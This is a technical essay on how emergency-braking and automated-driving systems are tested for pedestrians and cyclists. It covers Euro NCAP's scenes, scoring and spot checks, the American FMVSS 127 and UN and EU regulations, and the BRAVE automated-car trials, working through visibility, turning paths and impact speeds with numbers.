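Driving more slowly hardly lengthens the time the child is in view, which depends mostly on how far the child has to walk. Slower cars do better because they need less time to stop.

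The sideways gap between the test car and the parked cars affects how long the child is in view far more than any other distance does. Moving the parked cars 10 cm closer to the test car shortens that time by 0.07 seconds, while moving them 10 cm closer to the child's path shortens it by only 0.01 seconds at 40 km/h.

The impact location also has a large effect, since a child heading for the 25% point has a shorter distance to walk. At 40 km/h that child is in view for 1.16 seconds instead of 1.46. At 60 km/h the child is in view for 1.12 seconds, which leaves 0.08 seconds for recognition. A camera that takes 30 pictures a second would record two or three in that time. To avoid this collision completely, a car would have to recognise part of the child earlier or slow down because of the parked cars.

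Some of the assumptions are pessimistic. An arm or leg 20 cm ahead of the hip comes into view 0.14 seconds earlier. The parked car nearest the child is a small family car, and Euro NCAP requires the front edge of its bonnet to be 65 to 85 cm high. The child is 1.15 m tall, so a camera behind the windscreen may detect the head above the bonnet. If only the part of the parked car behind the bonnet hides the head, it comes into view about 0.1 seconds earlier at 40 km/h. The camera's position matters little at that speed, since placing it 2 m behind the front of the car shortens the time in view by only 0.01 seconds.

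Euro NCAP's variants of the scene change these details. In one, the larger parked vehicle, a small SUV between 1.5 and 1.8 m high, stands next to the child's path, which may block the view over the bonnet. In another, the child walks out between two vehicles 1.3 m apart. The vehicle beyond the child's path does not affect the sight line from an approaching car, but the software has to distinguish the child from the vehicle close behind. In a third, the child starts a metre nearer to the road and reaches walking speed 2.0 m from the centreline, almost exactly where it comes into view of a car travelling at 40 km/h.

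The BRAVE trials included a similar scene, with an adult dummy and one parked car. The automated car recognised the dummy's upper body while the parked car still partly hid the dummy, and in the 40 km/h test it stopped 3 cm short. Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues conclude that 40 km/h is the highest safe speed in this typical urban situation, and that their results fully support a 30 km/h limit in towns.

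The calculation supports the view that slower is safer, but the exact speed limit depends on the layout. If the parked cars in Euro NCAP's scene stood half a metre closer to the test car, the time for recognition at 40 km/h would fall from 0.76 to 0.40 seconds, about the same as at 60 km/h in the standard layout. The 3 cm margin therefore applies to one car in one layout, and a general speed limit needs broader evidence.

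The same formula works for a cyclist. One variant replaces the parked cars with a wall 3.25 m from the side of the test car and 3.75 m from the path of a cyclist riding at 10 km/h. For a car at 40 km/h, the crankshaft comes into view about 1.8 seconds before the impact, 5.1 m from the centreline. The bulletin gives the cyclist's steady-state distance as 4.5 m. If that is measured to the centre of the car, the bicycle is still accelerating when it comes into view, and a forecast based on its speed at that moment would underestimate how far it will travel.

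### When the car turns

When a car turns at a junction at constant speed, the time it takes to reach the collision point is the distance along its curved path divided by its speed. The laboratory therefore has to know the exact curve the car will follow.

A car can't move directly from a straight line into a circular arc, because its front wheels would have to change angle instantly. Euro NCAP therefore joins the two with a clothoid, a curve whose curvature increases in proportion to the distance travelled. A driver who turns the steering wheel at a steady rate while driving at constant speed follows roughly this curve.

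For a farside turn at 20 km/h, the first clothoid begins with a radius of 1,500 m, which is almost straight, and tightens to 14.75 m while the car turns through 21.79 degrees. The car then holds the 14.75 m radius for 46.42 degrees, and a second clothoid straightens it out over the last 21.79 degrees of the 90-degree turn. The length of a clothoid is twice its angle in radians, divided by the sum of 1/R at its two ends, where R is the radius. Here the length is 11.1 m, which takes 2.0 seconds at 20 km/h.

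| Turn | Tightest radius | Length of the turn | Duration | Greatest sideways acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Farside, 10 km/h | 9.00 m | 20.5 m | 7.4 s | 0.9 m/s² |
| Farside, 15 km/h | 11.75 m | 26.9 m | 6.5 s | 1.5 m/s² |
| Farside, 20 km/h | 14.75 m | 34.2 m | 6.2 s | 2.1 m/s² |
| Farside, 25 km/h | 14.75 m | 34.2 m | 4.9 s | 3.3 m/s² |
| Nearside, 10 km/h | 8.00 m | 18.9 m | 6.8 s | 1.0 m/s² |

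In the tightest part of the 20 km/h turn, a forecast that assumes a constant direction misplaces the car by 1.0 m after one second and 4.0 m after two. The one-second error is more than half the car's width, so software that ignores the curve can forecast a miss when the car is on course to hit a pedestrian.

The University of Waterloo team ran into this problem in their simulation. When they calculated the meeting point from the car's heading, a sharp turn moved that point away from the pedestrian, who then had to speed up rapidly to reach it. With a meeting point fixed on the car's planned path, the pedestrian could approach it at a much steadier pace.

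The formula for a crossing also fails if the car is still turning when it meets the target. In one cyclist scenario, the car turns to the farside across the path of an oncoming cyclist. The car approaches 1.75 m to one side of the centre marking, and the cyclist rides 2.75 m to the other side. On the 20 km/h path, the car has turned only 44 degrees when its front axle crosses the cyclist's line. The laboratory therefore has to calculate the position of the car's whole front at that angle to determine which part the bicycle's front wheel will reach.

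It also matters which point of the car follows the curve. According to *OSC NCAP scenarios*, a set of simulation files from the testing-software company Vector, Euro NCAP uses the centre of the front axle. OpenSCENARIO, the standard file format for simulated scenarios, uses the centre of the rear axle. Vector added a setting to correct this, but so far only its own simulator reads it. If the rear axle followed the curve on the 8.00 m nearside turn, a car with 2.7 m between its axles would swing its front axle about 44 cm too wide. This is about a quarter of the car's width, the same as the difference between neighbouring impact locations in Euro NCAP's tests.

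### Checking the timing at junctions

For a car turning across the path of a motorcycle, the protocols include a table for checking the timing, which gives the car's correct position when the motorcycle reaches a certain point. In the ANCAP version, a car turning at 20 km/h should be 22.02 m short of the collision point, measured along the approach road, when a motorcycle at 30 km/h is 33.33 m from it. These are the positions 4 seconds before impact at constant speed, since the motorcycle covers 33.33 m in that time and the car covers 22.22 m. The car's distance in the table is 0.20 m shorter because its path curves. Euro NCAP's 2026 table has different numbers only because it measures from the centre of the junction.

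Where both vehicles drive straight across a junction, Euro NCAP uses a formula for the time error:

time error = (distance from car to collision point)/(car's speed) − (distance from target to collision point)/(target's speed)

Each fraction is the time that vehicle still needs to reach the planned collision point. If the result is zero, the two vehicles arrive together, and if it is positive, the car arrives late. Euro NCAP defines this error only for tests with car and motorcycle targets and requires it to stay within 0.1 seconds of zero.

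The formula would also work for a pedestrian. Suppose that in a CPNA-25 run the car is 22.5 m from the collision point at 40.5 km/h, and the dummy has 2.70 m left to walk at 5 km/h. The car needs 2.00 seconds and the dummy 1.94, a time error of +0.06 seconds. Multiplying by v/W converts this to about 4 percentage points, so the car is on course to hit the dummy at 29% instead of 25%.

Euro NCAP could not simply extend the same limit to every pedestrian and cyclist test, though. A walking adult covers 14 cm in 0.1 seconds, close to the 15 cm that the American standard allows. A cyclist at 20 km/h covers 56 cm, so a run planned at the centre could end anywhere from 19 to 81%. A limit in centimetres, like the American one, would allow the same error for every target.

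## Running the test and scoring the result

Once the laboratory has calculated when to start the dummy, the crew has to reproduce that collision course with a real car on the track. Small differences in the set-up can determine whether the car stops just short of the dummy or touches it, and so change the score. Euro NCAP therefore regulates the track, the light, the car and the approach in detail.

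### Track, weather and light

The track must be dry and evenly paved, with a slope of at most 1% along the car's path and 3% across it. Its peak braking coefficient must be at least 0.9, so a standard reference tyre can brake at about 8.8 m/s².

Even a slope within the permitted limit can affect the result. Suppose a car brakes from 40 km/h at 8 m/s² on a level track and stops exactly at the dummy. On a 1% downhill slope, it needs 10 cm more to stop, so it hits the dummy at about 4 km/h.

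The crew keeps the area within 5 m of each side of the car's path, and for 20 m beyond the end of the run, free of other objects. This area also can't contain manhole covers or reflective studs, because they can disturb the sensors. The car may not pass under bridges, gantries or overhead signs.

Daylight runs need more than 2,000 lux, about the light of an overcast day, and no strong shadows apart from those of the car and the dummy. In direct sunlight, the car may not drive towards the sun or away from it. Night crossings take place under street lighting, and the car uses low beams. Night runs in which the dummy walks ahead of the car take place without street lighting, and the car uses low beams unless automatic high beams are standard equipment. The crew records the temperature, wind and light at least every half hour.

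### Preparing the car

The laboratory tests a new car on new tyres of the original make and size. If the manufacturer asks, it drives the car for up to 100 km in ordinary traffic so that the sensors can calibrate. If it skips this drive, it beds in the brakes with 20 stops from 56 km/h and three harder ones from 72 km/h, then drives for five minutes to cool them. It runs in the tyres with laps of a circle 30 m across and a series of swerves. It may make up to ten trial runs at the lowest speed to check that the system works.

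If the driver can adjust how early the car warns or brakes, the crew chooses the middle setting or, if there isn't one, the setting just later than the midpoint. The crew also switches off any pop-up bonnet or similar device that would fire when the car hits the dummy. The manufacturer's staff may attend and ask for changes, but Euro NCAP forbids them to alter anything that would influence the test.

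Some cars monitor the driver and brake earlier when the driver is distracted. If the manufacturer has claimed this feature for a scene, the laboratory tests with a driver whom the car classifies as distracted, or with the monitoring sensor covered. In the extended range, the car may withhold intervention entirely when the driver is attentive. A car can therefore earn extended-range points even if it brakes for a pedestrian only when the driver is distracted.

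### Tolerances before the car reacts

The official start depends on the scene. For a person moving ahead of the car, it comes at a TTC of 4 seconds. In a turn, it comes one second before the car starts to steer, and in a crossing, half a second after the dummy has reached its speed. From then on, the crew has to keep the car and the dummy within these limits:

| Quantity | Car | Pedestrian | Cyclist |
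|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Up to 1.0 km/h too fast, never too slow | ±0.2 km/h | ±0.5 km/h |
| Sideways position, crossing | ±0.05 m | ±0.05 m | ±0.05 m |
| Sideways position, moving ahead of the car | ±0.05 m | ±0.15 m | ±0.15 m |
| Sideways speed | No limit | ±0.15 m/s | ±0.15 m/s |
| Rate of rotation (yaw) | ±1.0° per second | No limit | No limit |
| Steering wheel movement | ±15° per second | No limit | No limit |

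In a turning run, the car may be up to 0.10 m off its intended path during the turn, and the limits on rotation and steering movement apply only until the turn begins.

The limits apply only until the car warns, brakes or intervenes in some other way. After that, the laboratory is measuring the car's speed and path. If the limit on speed still applied, any run in which the car braked would be invalid.

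The laboratory has to determine exactly when the car reacts. It finds the first point in the record where the car is slowing by more than 3 m/s², then goes back to where the deceleration first passed 1 m/s² and takes that as the start of braking. The 3 m/s² threshold prevents a bump in the road, or slight slowing for another reason, from counting as emergency braking. The laboratory smooths the acceleration data with a filter that does not delay the signal, since a delay would make every car appear to react late.

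A small difference in speed between two valid runs can determine whether the car hits the dummy. Suppose a car always starts braking at a TTC of 0.7 seconds and decelerates at 8 m/s². From 40 km/h it stops 6 cm short of the dummy. From 41 km/h, which is also valid, it hits the dummy at about 5 km/h. A careful laboratory therefore aims for the bottom of the permitted speed range.

FMVSS 127, as published in the eCFR, requires the dummy to stay within 0.4 km/h of its intended speed until the run ends, not just until the car reacts. This is the better rule because the dummy's speed after braking begins affects whether it gets out of the car's path in time.

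### From two outlines to an impact speed

The laboratory reconstructs the run from the position data. The impact speed is the car's speed in the first sample where its outline touches the dummy's virtual box, or zero if they never touch.

At 100 samples a second, a car braking at 8 m/s² slows by only 0.3 km/h between samples, so the sampling rate causes little error. Position errors matter more when the car has almost stopped. A car that needs another 3 cm to stop hits the dummy at 2.5 km/h, so a position error of 3 cm, which is within the required accuracy, can cause a stop just short of the dummy to be recorded as an impact.

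For crossing dummies, the score depends on the car's speed at impact. For a dummy moving in the same direction ahead of the car, the laboratory subtracts the dummy's speed, so a car travelling at 24 km/h that hits a dummy walking at 5 km/h is scored on a relative speed of 19 km/h.

Euro NCAP then converts the speed into a colour, using bands that depend on the test speed. The bands below come from its worked example of a motorcycle test at 60 km/h, but the same chart applies to pedestrians and cyclists who cross or move ahead of the car.

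| Colour | Impact speed | Speed accepted when checking a prediction | Value of a standard-range cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0 km/h | Below 2 km/h | 1.00 |
| Yellow | Up to 10 km/h | Up to 12 km/h | 0.75 |
| Orange | 10–20 km/h | 8–22 km/h | 0.50 |
| Brown | 20–30 km/h | 18–32 km/h | 0.25 |
| Red | Above 30 km/h | – | 0 |

The third column includes a tolerance of 2 km/h, because results vary between laboratories, in-house tests and simulations. The tolerance is much tighter for a green prediction than for the others. At a deceleration of 8 m/s², a car needs 2 cm more braking distance to stop than to hit the dummy at 2 km/h, and at 40 km/h it covers that distance in less than 0.002 seconds. Reducing the impact speed from 22 to 20 km/h takes 40 cm.

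Turning scenes have no intermediate colours, and any contact is scored red. The turning car may enter a pedestrian's path if it stops before contact, but it may not enter a cyclist's path at all.

In the warning tests behind a walking adult or a cyclist, a cell is green if the alarm sounds at a TTC of at least 1.7 seconds. The run ends when the alarm sounds or, if it doesn't, when the TTC falls to 1.5 seconds, at which point the test driver may start to swerve. A warning at 1.7 seconds is late for a driver who only brakes. At 80 km/h behind a person walking at 5 km/h, a driver who takes 1.2 seconds to react has half a second left. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would still hit the person at a relative speed of about 59 km/h. The warning is more useful to a driver who steers.

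### From colours to points

To score any points, the car must meet some entry conditions. Emergency braking must be on at the start of every journey, and the driver must not be able to switch it off with a single short button press. The car must also warn or brake from 10 km/h, by day and at night, for an adult who walks from the nearside to the 75% point.

The scene with a cyclist who comes from behind parked cars shows how the points add up. It is worth 2.5 points: 2.0 for the standard range, 0.25 for the extended range and 0.25 for robustness layers. Suppose 20 of its 30 cells are standard and 10 are extended, and the standard cells have these colours:

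| Colour | Cells | Value per cell | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 10 | 1.00 | 10.0 |
| Yellow | 4 | 0.75 | 3.0 |
| Orange | 3 | 0.50 | 1.5 |
| Brown | 2 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Red | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 20 | | 15.0 |

The car has 15 of a possible 20, or 75%, so it earns 1.50 of the 2.0 points.

In the extended range, every colour except red counts as a full cell, but Euro NCAP rounds the total down in steps. A car with at least 50% of the cells gets half the points, one with at least 75% gets three-quarters, and only a car with all of them gets full points. If 8 of the 10 extended cells are better than red, the car gets three-quarters of 0.25 points, or 0.19.

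A car can earn robustness points only if it has at least half of the scene's standard-range points. Ten layers apply to this scene, so each one the manufacturer claims is worth 0.025 points. With six claimed layers, the car earns 0.15 robustness points and a total of 1.84 out of 2.5 points for the scene.

### Predictions and spot checks

The colours in this calculation are the manufacturer's predictions. Euro NCAP randomly selects cells not predicted red for the laboratory to check. In each pedestrian and cyclist scene, the laboratory checks three standard cells and two extended ones. Day and night count as separate scenes, so the laboratory checks 45 of the 246 cells in the crossing scenes.

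A car passes a check if it does at least as well as predicted. If it does worse, the manufacturer can pay for two more runs, and the car has to pass both. A car that achieves its predicted colour in 90% of runs therefore passes a check 98% of the time.

Manufacturers can predict the colours from simulation or state them without evidence, which Euro NCAP calls a self-claim. A manufacturer that uses simulation must simulate every cell in the range it claims. If the simulation doesn't meet the acceptance criteria in a separate protocol, the laboratory treats the predictions for the whole group of scenes as self-claims.

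The type of prediction determines how much of its predicted score the car keeps after failed checks:

| Checks passed | Simulated predictions | Self-claimed predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: 3 of 3 | 100% | 100% |
| Standard: 2 of 3 | 67% | 67% |
| Standard: 1 of 3 | 33% | 0% |
| Extended: 2 of 2 | 100% | 100% |
| Extended: 1 of 2 | 50% | 0% |

In the hidden-cyclist example, one failed standard check lowers the standard score from 1.50 to about 1.00. With two failures, the score is about 0.50 if the predictions were simulated and zero if they were self-claimed.

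A manufacturer that knows its car well gains little from this protection. If each check has a 90% chance of success, simulation saves about 0.03 points on average in this scene. That is a weak reason to build a validated simulation, although many carmakers need one for development anyway.

The checks also deter exaggeration less than they seem to. Suppose a car earns green in 19 of 20 standard cells and red in the last one, and the manufacturer claims green for all 20. An honest prediction earns 1.90 points. The false one has a 15% chance of being caught, which would cut the score by a third, so it also earns 1.90 on average.

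Exaggerating a mediocre result is a worse bet than exaggerating one that would earn nothing, because the honest colour would have earned some points. If five of the 20 cells are actually orange and the rest are green, an honest prediction earns 1.75 points. Claiming that all 20 are green earns 2.0 points about 40% of the time but only 1.41 on average. These figures leave out the extra runs and any other penalty for a false prediction.

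### The robustness layers

The manufacturer also states which robustness layers its car can cope with, and Euro NCAP sets the values, partly in the protocol and partly in Euro NCAP's bulletin on the subject. The main ones for pedestrians and cyclists are:

| Layer | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster target, crossing | +3 km/h | +5 km/h | Better than red |
| Slower target, crossing | −2 km/h | −3 km/h | Predicted colour or better |
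| Faster target, car turning | +3 km/h | +5 km/h | Predicted colour or better |
| Heading, crossing | −10° or +20°; hidden child +20° | Nearside +20°; farside −20°; hidden −10° or +20° | Predicted colour or better |
| Starting position, crossing | 25% closer to the impact point | 25% closer to the impact point | Better than red |
| Starting position, car turning | 25% closer to the impact point | Path moved 0.5 m to either side | Predicted colour or better |
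| Human driver before the crash | Driver steers and controls the speed | Driver steers and controls the speed | Predicted colour or better |
| Clutter, crossing in open view | Objects near the dummy's path | Pole or stopped SUV | Better than red |
| Darkness (1 lux) in daytime-only scenes | Car turning | All scenes | Better than red |

The pass requirement is less strict for layers that make a scene harder. If the pedestrian walks at 8 km/h instead of 5 km/h, a car travelling at 60 km/h can hit the dummy at up to 30 km/h and still pass that layer.

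In the human-driver layer, the test driver takes over the steering and accelerator 4 seconds before impact in a crossing. When the dummy moves ahead of the car, the driver takes over the accelerator 8 seconds before impact. The driver may look at the car's screen or a phone to avoid reacting to the dummy. In a turn, the driver steers by hand towards the planned impact point and may be up to 0.4 m off the intended path.

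In the clutter cases for an adult coming from the nearside, the bulletin lists lamp posts, traffic lights, sign poles, bins, bollards, parked bicycles, a standing pedestrian and a parked SUV. Most stand 2.5 m from the car's centreline and 1.0 to 1.5 m in front of the dummy's path. If a car at 40 km/h has its sensor at the centre of its front, a lamp post 23 cm thick hides part of the dummy about 1.6 seconds before impact. The car doesn't have to brake until 0.69 seconds before impact, so the post is a problem mainly for software that loses track of the dummy and has to recognise it again.

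For each scene, Euro NCAP randomly picks one layer from those that change the driver's input or the target's speed, heading or starting position. The laboratory drives the standard checks with that layer added. If the car does worse than predicted, it fails the layer, and the laboratory repeats the run without the layer. A layer that the car fails in two pedestrian scenes counts as failed in all pedestrian scenes.

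The laboratory tests the clutter, darkness and changed-obstruction layers only if Euro NCAP's secretariat asks. The manufacturer supplies evidence from real driving for these layers, and for different clothing, people on standing scooters and bad weather.

A car that fails the target-speed layer in every pedestrian scene loses less than 0.08 points, so the rating adds little to the good reasons manufacturers already have to make their cars robust.

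### Rules without partial credit

A car that hits the dummy at 1 km/h in one of Euro NCAP's checks still counts as green, but it fails under FMVSS 127. The text in eCFR requires the car to warn the driver and brake without hitting the dummy, and it allows no second attempt. The warning may be in any setting the driver can choose, including the one that warns latest.

The American test conditions also differ from Euro NCAP's. The temperature can be as low as 0°C, and the track lighting in dark tests can't exceed 0.2 lux. The track needs a friction coefficient of 1.02, but this doesn't mean it has much more grip than a European track, because the two rules use different reference tyres. The tester must fully release the accelerator within half a second of the warning or the start of braking, whereas a Euro NCAP crew waits until the car has lost 5 km/h. Releasing it earlier can help a car slightly,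 particularly an electric one that slows as soon as the pedal comes up.

UN Regulation 152 requires the car to avoid the dummy at lower test speeds. At higher speeds, the car may hit the dummy as long as the impact speed stays below a limit. The laboratory runs each test twice and adds a third run if one fails. The car passes a test with two successful runs, but no more than a tenth of all its pedestrian runs may fail.

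The rules produce very different results for a car that meets the requirement in 90% of runs:

| Rule | What the car has to do | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| Euro NCAP, one check | Succeed in the first run or in both extra runs | 98% |
| UN Regulation 152, one test | Succeed in two of at most three runs | 97% |
| FMVSS 127, one run | Succeed | 90% |
| FMVSS 127, five runs | Succeed every time | 59% |

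Carmakers' main objection to the American rule is that no braking system performs identically in every run, so a rule that tolerates no failures can fail a car that nearly always works. The physics supports the claim about variation, because a car that would just stop from 40 km/h will hit the dummy at almost 11 km/h if it recognises the dummy 0.05 seconds later. The early dummy workshops had already recorded this kind of variation.

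The objection is also a legal one, because the law requires federal safety standards to be practicable. In its May 2024 rule, NHTSA replied that many cars from model years 2019 and 2020 had repeatedly avoided the pedestrian dummy, even at speeds above those in the agency's existing test procedures. Toyota, Volkswagen and the small sports-car maker Glickenhaus were among those who then petitioned NHTSA to reconsider the rule (NHTSA, 2025), but the standard still does not allow a failed run.

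The reply shows that some cars could avoid contact repeatedly, which is good evidence against the claim that nobody can meet the standard. It is weaker evidence about variation, because a few clean runs can't distinguish a car that fails once in 20 attempts from one that never fails. NHTSA cited inconsistent results as a reason for its proposed delay, and its administrator, Jonathan Morrison, said the technology "has not progressed as much as expected". The proposal would also clarify how far the car's speed may deviate during a test.

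A manufacturer can allow for variation in recognition time by making the car brake earlier, but the car will then brake unnecessarily more often. If recognition times have a standard deviation of 0.05 seconds and the manufacturer wants a margin of three standard deviations, the car has to brake 0.15 seconds earlier, when a walking pedestrian is 21 cm further from its path.

FMVSS 127 includes two tests for false alarms, but neither involves a pedestrian. The car drives over a steel plate at 80 km/h in one and between two parked cars 4.5 m apart in the other. In both tests, it may not brake harder than the driver by 0.25 g or more, where 1 g is the acceleration due to gravity. A car could pass both and still brake too often for people on the pavement.

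A strict no-contact rule is reasonable for a law meant to prevent deaths. Allowing one failure in three runs would let a car pass even if it hit the pedestrian in a noticeable share of identical emergencies. A fairer compromise would keep the rule at speeds where cars already meet it reliably and allow a repeat run only at the highest speeds and in the dark.

### How runs go wrong

Most invalid runs are easy to spot because a speed or position leaves its permitted range before the car reacts. The crew discards and repeats these runs. Some faults leave every value within its limits, and engineers find them only by comparing several measurements.

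A satellite positioning error appears as a sudden jump in position. A car at 40 km/h moves 11 cm between samples, so if its position changes by 30 cm from one sample to the next while its speed stays the same, the position is wrong. A clock error between the car and the dummy is harder to detect. One possible sign is a jolt in the dummy's own data before the two outlines meet in the reconstruction. Another is a mark on the car from an impact that doesn't appear in the reconstruction.

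If the accelerator robot releases the pedal too late, it can override the car's braking. The car begins to slow, then holds its speed or accelerates again, although the dummy is still ahead. Comparing the pedal position with the deceleration shows that the robot caused this. An engineer who looked only at the impact speed would blame the car's software.

When a run ends in an unexpected impact, the car may have recognised the dummy late or braked weakly. The start of braking and the steady deceleration that follows help to separate the two causes. If braking starts at the usual TTC but reaches only 8 m/s² instead of 9, the tyres, brakes or track have probably changed, and the car needs an extra 0.86 m to stop from 40 km/h. If the deceleration is normal but starts late, the car recognised the dummy late, either because the software varies from run to run or because the dummy, the light or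 the background has changed.

To check whether the car is causing the late reactions, the crew can repeat the run with a fresh dummy in the same light. If the late reactions continue at random, they are probably a property of the car and should count toward its score.

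## Testing vehicles that drive themselves

An automated driving system (ADS) chooses its own speed well before any emergency, so a run in which a robot holds the car at 40 km/h does not test much of what the system does. The older rules for such systems contain figures that a laboratory can check with a dummy. The rules the United Nations approved in 2026 rely more on the manufacturer's documents and on what happens once the vehicles are in service.

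### Motorway systems under UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157, from 2020, covers automated lane keeping, in which the car steers, brakes and accelerates by itself within its lane. It applies to motorways and similar roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists, so its pedestrian tests cover people who are on the road despite the ban.

In one test the dummy stands in the lane, and in another it crosses at 5 km/h. The car must avoid a crossing pedestrian in open view if the expected impact point is within 0.2 m of the car's centreline, the same band as in UN Regulation 152. The requirement applies up to the system's top speed, which the original text limited to 60 km/h.

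The UN has since raised the speed cap for these systems to 130 km/h. At that speed, a car that brakes at 8 m/s² needs 81 m to stop. It has to start braking 2.3 seconds before it would hit a pedestrian walking towards the centre of its front, when the pedestrian is still 2.2 m outside its path.

### The European Union's figures for town driving

The European Union's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles, including shuttles and robotaxis. At speeds up to 60 km/h, the vehicle must avoid a pedestrian crossing in open view at up to 5 km/h and a cyclist crossing at up to 15 km/h. This applies during any manoeuvre, including turns, which Euro NCAP tests only up to 25 km/h. For motorways, the regulation refers to the pedestrian scenarios of UN Regulation 157.

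The clause on crossings gives no impact location. It allows Euro NCAP's scenarios to be used as guidance, but two of them, the adult running at 8 km/h and the cyclist coming from the farside at 20 km/h, are faster than the speeds it covers. For people moving that fast, the system may switch from avoiding the collision to reducing its severity, but only if the manufacturer can show that this makes people safer.

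If something hides the pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle only has to slow by at least 20 km/h before impact. A vehicle travelling at 60 km/h can therefore hit a child at 40 km/h and still meet this requirement, although Euro NCAP would score that result red. To lose 20 km/h at 8 m/s², the vehicle has to start braking 0.58 seconds before it would reach the child at 60 km/h, compared with 1.04 seconds to stop completely. In Euro NCAP's hidden-child scene, this leaves 0.85 seconds to recognise the child instead of 0.39.

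The European rule also covers a cyclist who swerves into the vehicle's lane, which no scene in Euro NCAP's grid does. The vehicle must avoid the collision if the TTC, at the moment the cyclist is more than 30 cm inside the lane, is at least:

TTC = v/(2β) + ρ + τ/2

Here v is the difference in speed, β is the assumed deceleration of 6 m/s², ρ is the 0.1-second delay before braking, and τ is the 0.3 seconds needed to reach full braking. For a car at 40 km/h behind a cyclist at 15 km/h, the result is 0.83 seconds, or a gap of 5.8 m. The duty applies only if the cyclist was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before swerving.

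The rule assumes that a shuttle with standing passengers brakes at 2.4 m/s² when another vehicle cuts in, because harder braking could make them fall. When a pedestrian or cyclist is in danger, it assumes 6 m/s², even with passengers standing. This is consistent with another clause, which forbids manufacturers from ranking the lives of people outside the vehicle below those of its occupants.

For approval, the authority reviews the manufacturer's safety documents, selects functions to test on a track and checks how the vehicle behaves in real traffic. The rule's indicative target is no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. One vehicle would have to drive continuously for more than 1,100 years to cover that time, so dummy tests cannot show that a system meets the target.

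### Valet parking

Until recently, a manufacturer could register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of one type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifts that limit for automated valet parking, in which the car drives itself to and from a parking space. The regulation caps the car's speed at 30 km/h and requires the car to avoid every collision with a person or obstacle in its direction of travel, hidden or not.

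The test object must stand in several places where a sensor might miss it, such as behind a curve, near the top of a ramp and in the middle of a parking space. In another test, it moves towards the side of the car. If the car stops for an object, it must continue once the crew removes the object.

The manufacturer specifies the test object, which the European Commission calls the "smallest relevant object" and defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. This is the test's weak point, because a system with poorer sensors could be given an easier test. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and should insist that the object represent a small child, since the 2022 regulation calls for special attention to children and prams in car parks.

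| Rule | Pedestrian | Cyclist | Car speed | Required result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 157, original text | Standing, or crossing at up to 5 km/h | Road closed to cyclists | Up to 60 km/h | No collision |
| European Union, open view | Crossing at up to 5 km/h | Crossing at up to 15 km/h | Up to 60 km/h | No collision |
| European Union, hidden | Crossing | Crossing | Not stated | Impact speed at least 20 km/h lower |
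| European Commission, valet parking | Smallest relevant object | Smallest relevant object | Up to 30 km/h | No collision |

### The UN's general regulation of 2026

The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations approved the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Global Issues' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules take effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026).

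That date is still conditional for UN Regulation 185, the text for countries that use type approval. According to a notice the United Nations (2026) sent on 30 July, the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying agreement object within six months, so it is not yet in force as of early December 2026.

A parallel text, Global Technical Regulation 26, comes under a separate agreement. NHTSA (2026), the American regulator, asked for public comments on the draft, partly to decide how it might relate to future American rules.

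Neither text resembles UN Regulation 152, which prescribes the dummy's speed and the highest permitted impact speed. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules, reproduces the report of the forum's March meeting in *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). At that meeting, the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained that the drafts depend less on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria than on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument that the system is safe enough) and monitoring of the vehicles in service.

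The manufacturer still has to test in simulation, on tracks and on real roads, according to the summary of the global text in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). But the manufacturer and the authority have more freedom to decide which dummy tests provide enough evidence.

This freedom makes it harder to tune a system to a known list of test runs. It also makes approvals harder to compare, because two authorities may accept different evidence for the same kind of vehicle. Work on common interpretations has begun, and a guidance document went to the forum's November meeting, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). China is basing its national rule on the global text but adding more detailed provisions.

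The European combination seems better for pedestrians. It also requires a safety case, but it adds a few numerical requirements that every vehicle must meet and that an outside laboratory can check in an afternoon.

### The BRAVE trials

In the EU-funded BRAVE project, Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues, mostly from the University of Alcalá in Spain, tested their automated car at UTAC, a French test centre that also runs Euro NCAP tests. The car carried a lidar, three radars and several cameras. Its software was designed to predict what people and other vehicles would do next.

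In one scene, the pedestrian dummy could turn its head. It walked along the road, stopped, turned its face towards the car and then crossed. The software located the dummy's facial features in the camera image and used them to determine whether the dummy was looking at the car. When the dummy was looking, the car switched on a green light to show that it would give way, and began to slow. It stopped from 40 km/h with 6 to 7 m left between it and the dummy.

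In the run at the same speed with the dummy hidden behind a parked car, prediction did not help. The car braked as hard as it could and stopped 3 cm short of the dummy.

The head-turning result is weaker evidence that the software can predict crossing than the distances suggest. The team chose a signal that its software could recognise, and in this scene the dummy always crossed after giving it, whereas a real pedestrian may look at a car and then wait. The trial shows that the software detected the gesture and that the car responded smoothly, but not how often the gesture means that someone will cross.

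The cyclist dummy rode ahead of the car at 15 km/h, 0.45 m to one side of the car's centreline. The car detected it from 100 m away, more than 14 seconds before it would have hit the dummy at 40 km/h. It slowed to 20 km/h, waited for the oncoming lane to clear and overtook with 4 m between them. The team did not use learned prediction in this test because the dummy rode straight ahead.

Prediction helped most with a car-shaped target that cut in from a slip road. The software recognised the lane change after 0.77 seconds on average, against 1.56 seconds for a simpler forecasting method. UTAC gave the car full points in the scenes that matched Euro NCAP's, but noted that Euro NCAP had written those protocols for emergency braking.

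### Do the trials support a 30 km/h limit?

The 3 cm margin is the basis on which Izquierdo Gonzalo and colleagues support a 30 km/h limit in towns. Euro NCAP's hidden-child scene offers a way to test that inference. Suppose a car brakes at 8 m/s² and, like theirs, stops 3 cm short from 40 km/h when the child is heading for the centre of its front. It must then react 0.76 seconds after the child comes into view. With the same reaction time, the results at other speeds and impact locations are:

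| Car speed | Child heading for the centre | Child heading for the 25% point |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | Stops 1.7 m short | Hits the child at 12 km/h |
| 40 km/h | Stops 3 cm short | Hits the child at 26 km/h |
| 50 km/h | Hits the child at 23 km/h | – |

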